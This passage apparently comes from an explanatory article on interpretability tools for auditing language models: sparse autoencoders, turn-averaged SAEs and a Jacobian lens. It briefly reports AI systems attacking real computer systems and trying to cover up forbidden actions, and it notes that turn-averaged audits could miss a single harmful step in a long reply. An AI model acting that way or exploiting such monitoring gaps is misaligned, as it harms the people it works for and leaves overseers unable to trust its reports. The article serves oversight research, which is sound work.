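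Lindsey's reasons concern the abilities of newer models more than the test results that moved Google DeepMind. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If less of a model's thinking appears in its text, researchers need other ways to inspect it. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident.

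No single tool is best for these needs. In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved version of its Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer, rather than a dictionary of latents, to read out the concepts a model represents there. Cammarata, at Goodfire, is more hopeful than before about understanding whole networks, but by studying their neurons directly.

Anthropic was still developing SAEs in 2026, and in June it called them a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour. It said its researchers identify the important latents in a worrying transcript, then use them to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. Finding the important latents is difficult because there are so many to read. With 50 latents active per token, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 latent activations, many of which concern grammar or individual words.

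Der, Kamath and Thompson, working in Anthropic's Fellows programme, tried to reduce the number of active latents per reply with turn-averaged SAEs. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a conversation turn and trained an SAE on these averages, so a whole reply has only about 50 active latents. In one test, a model wrongly claimed that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

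In a comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred turn-averaged latents to ordinary ones as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often identify specific words. A direction that appears on only one token of a 500-token reply keeps 1/500 of its strength in the average, so an audit that uses turn-averaged latents could miss a single harmful step in a long reply.
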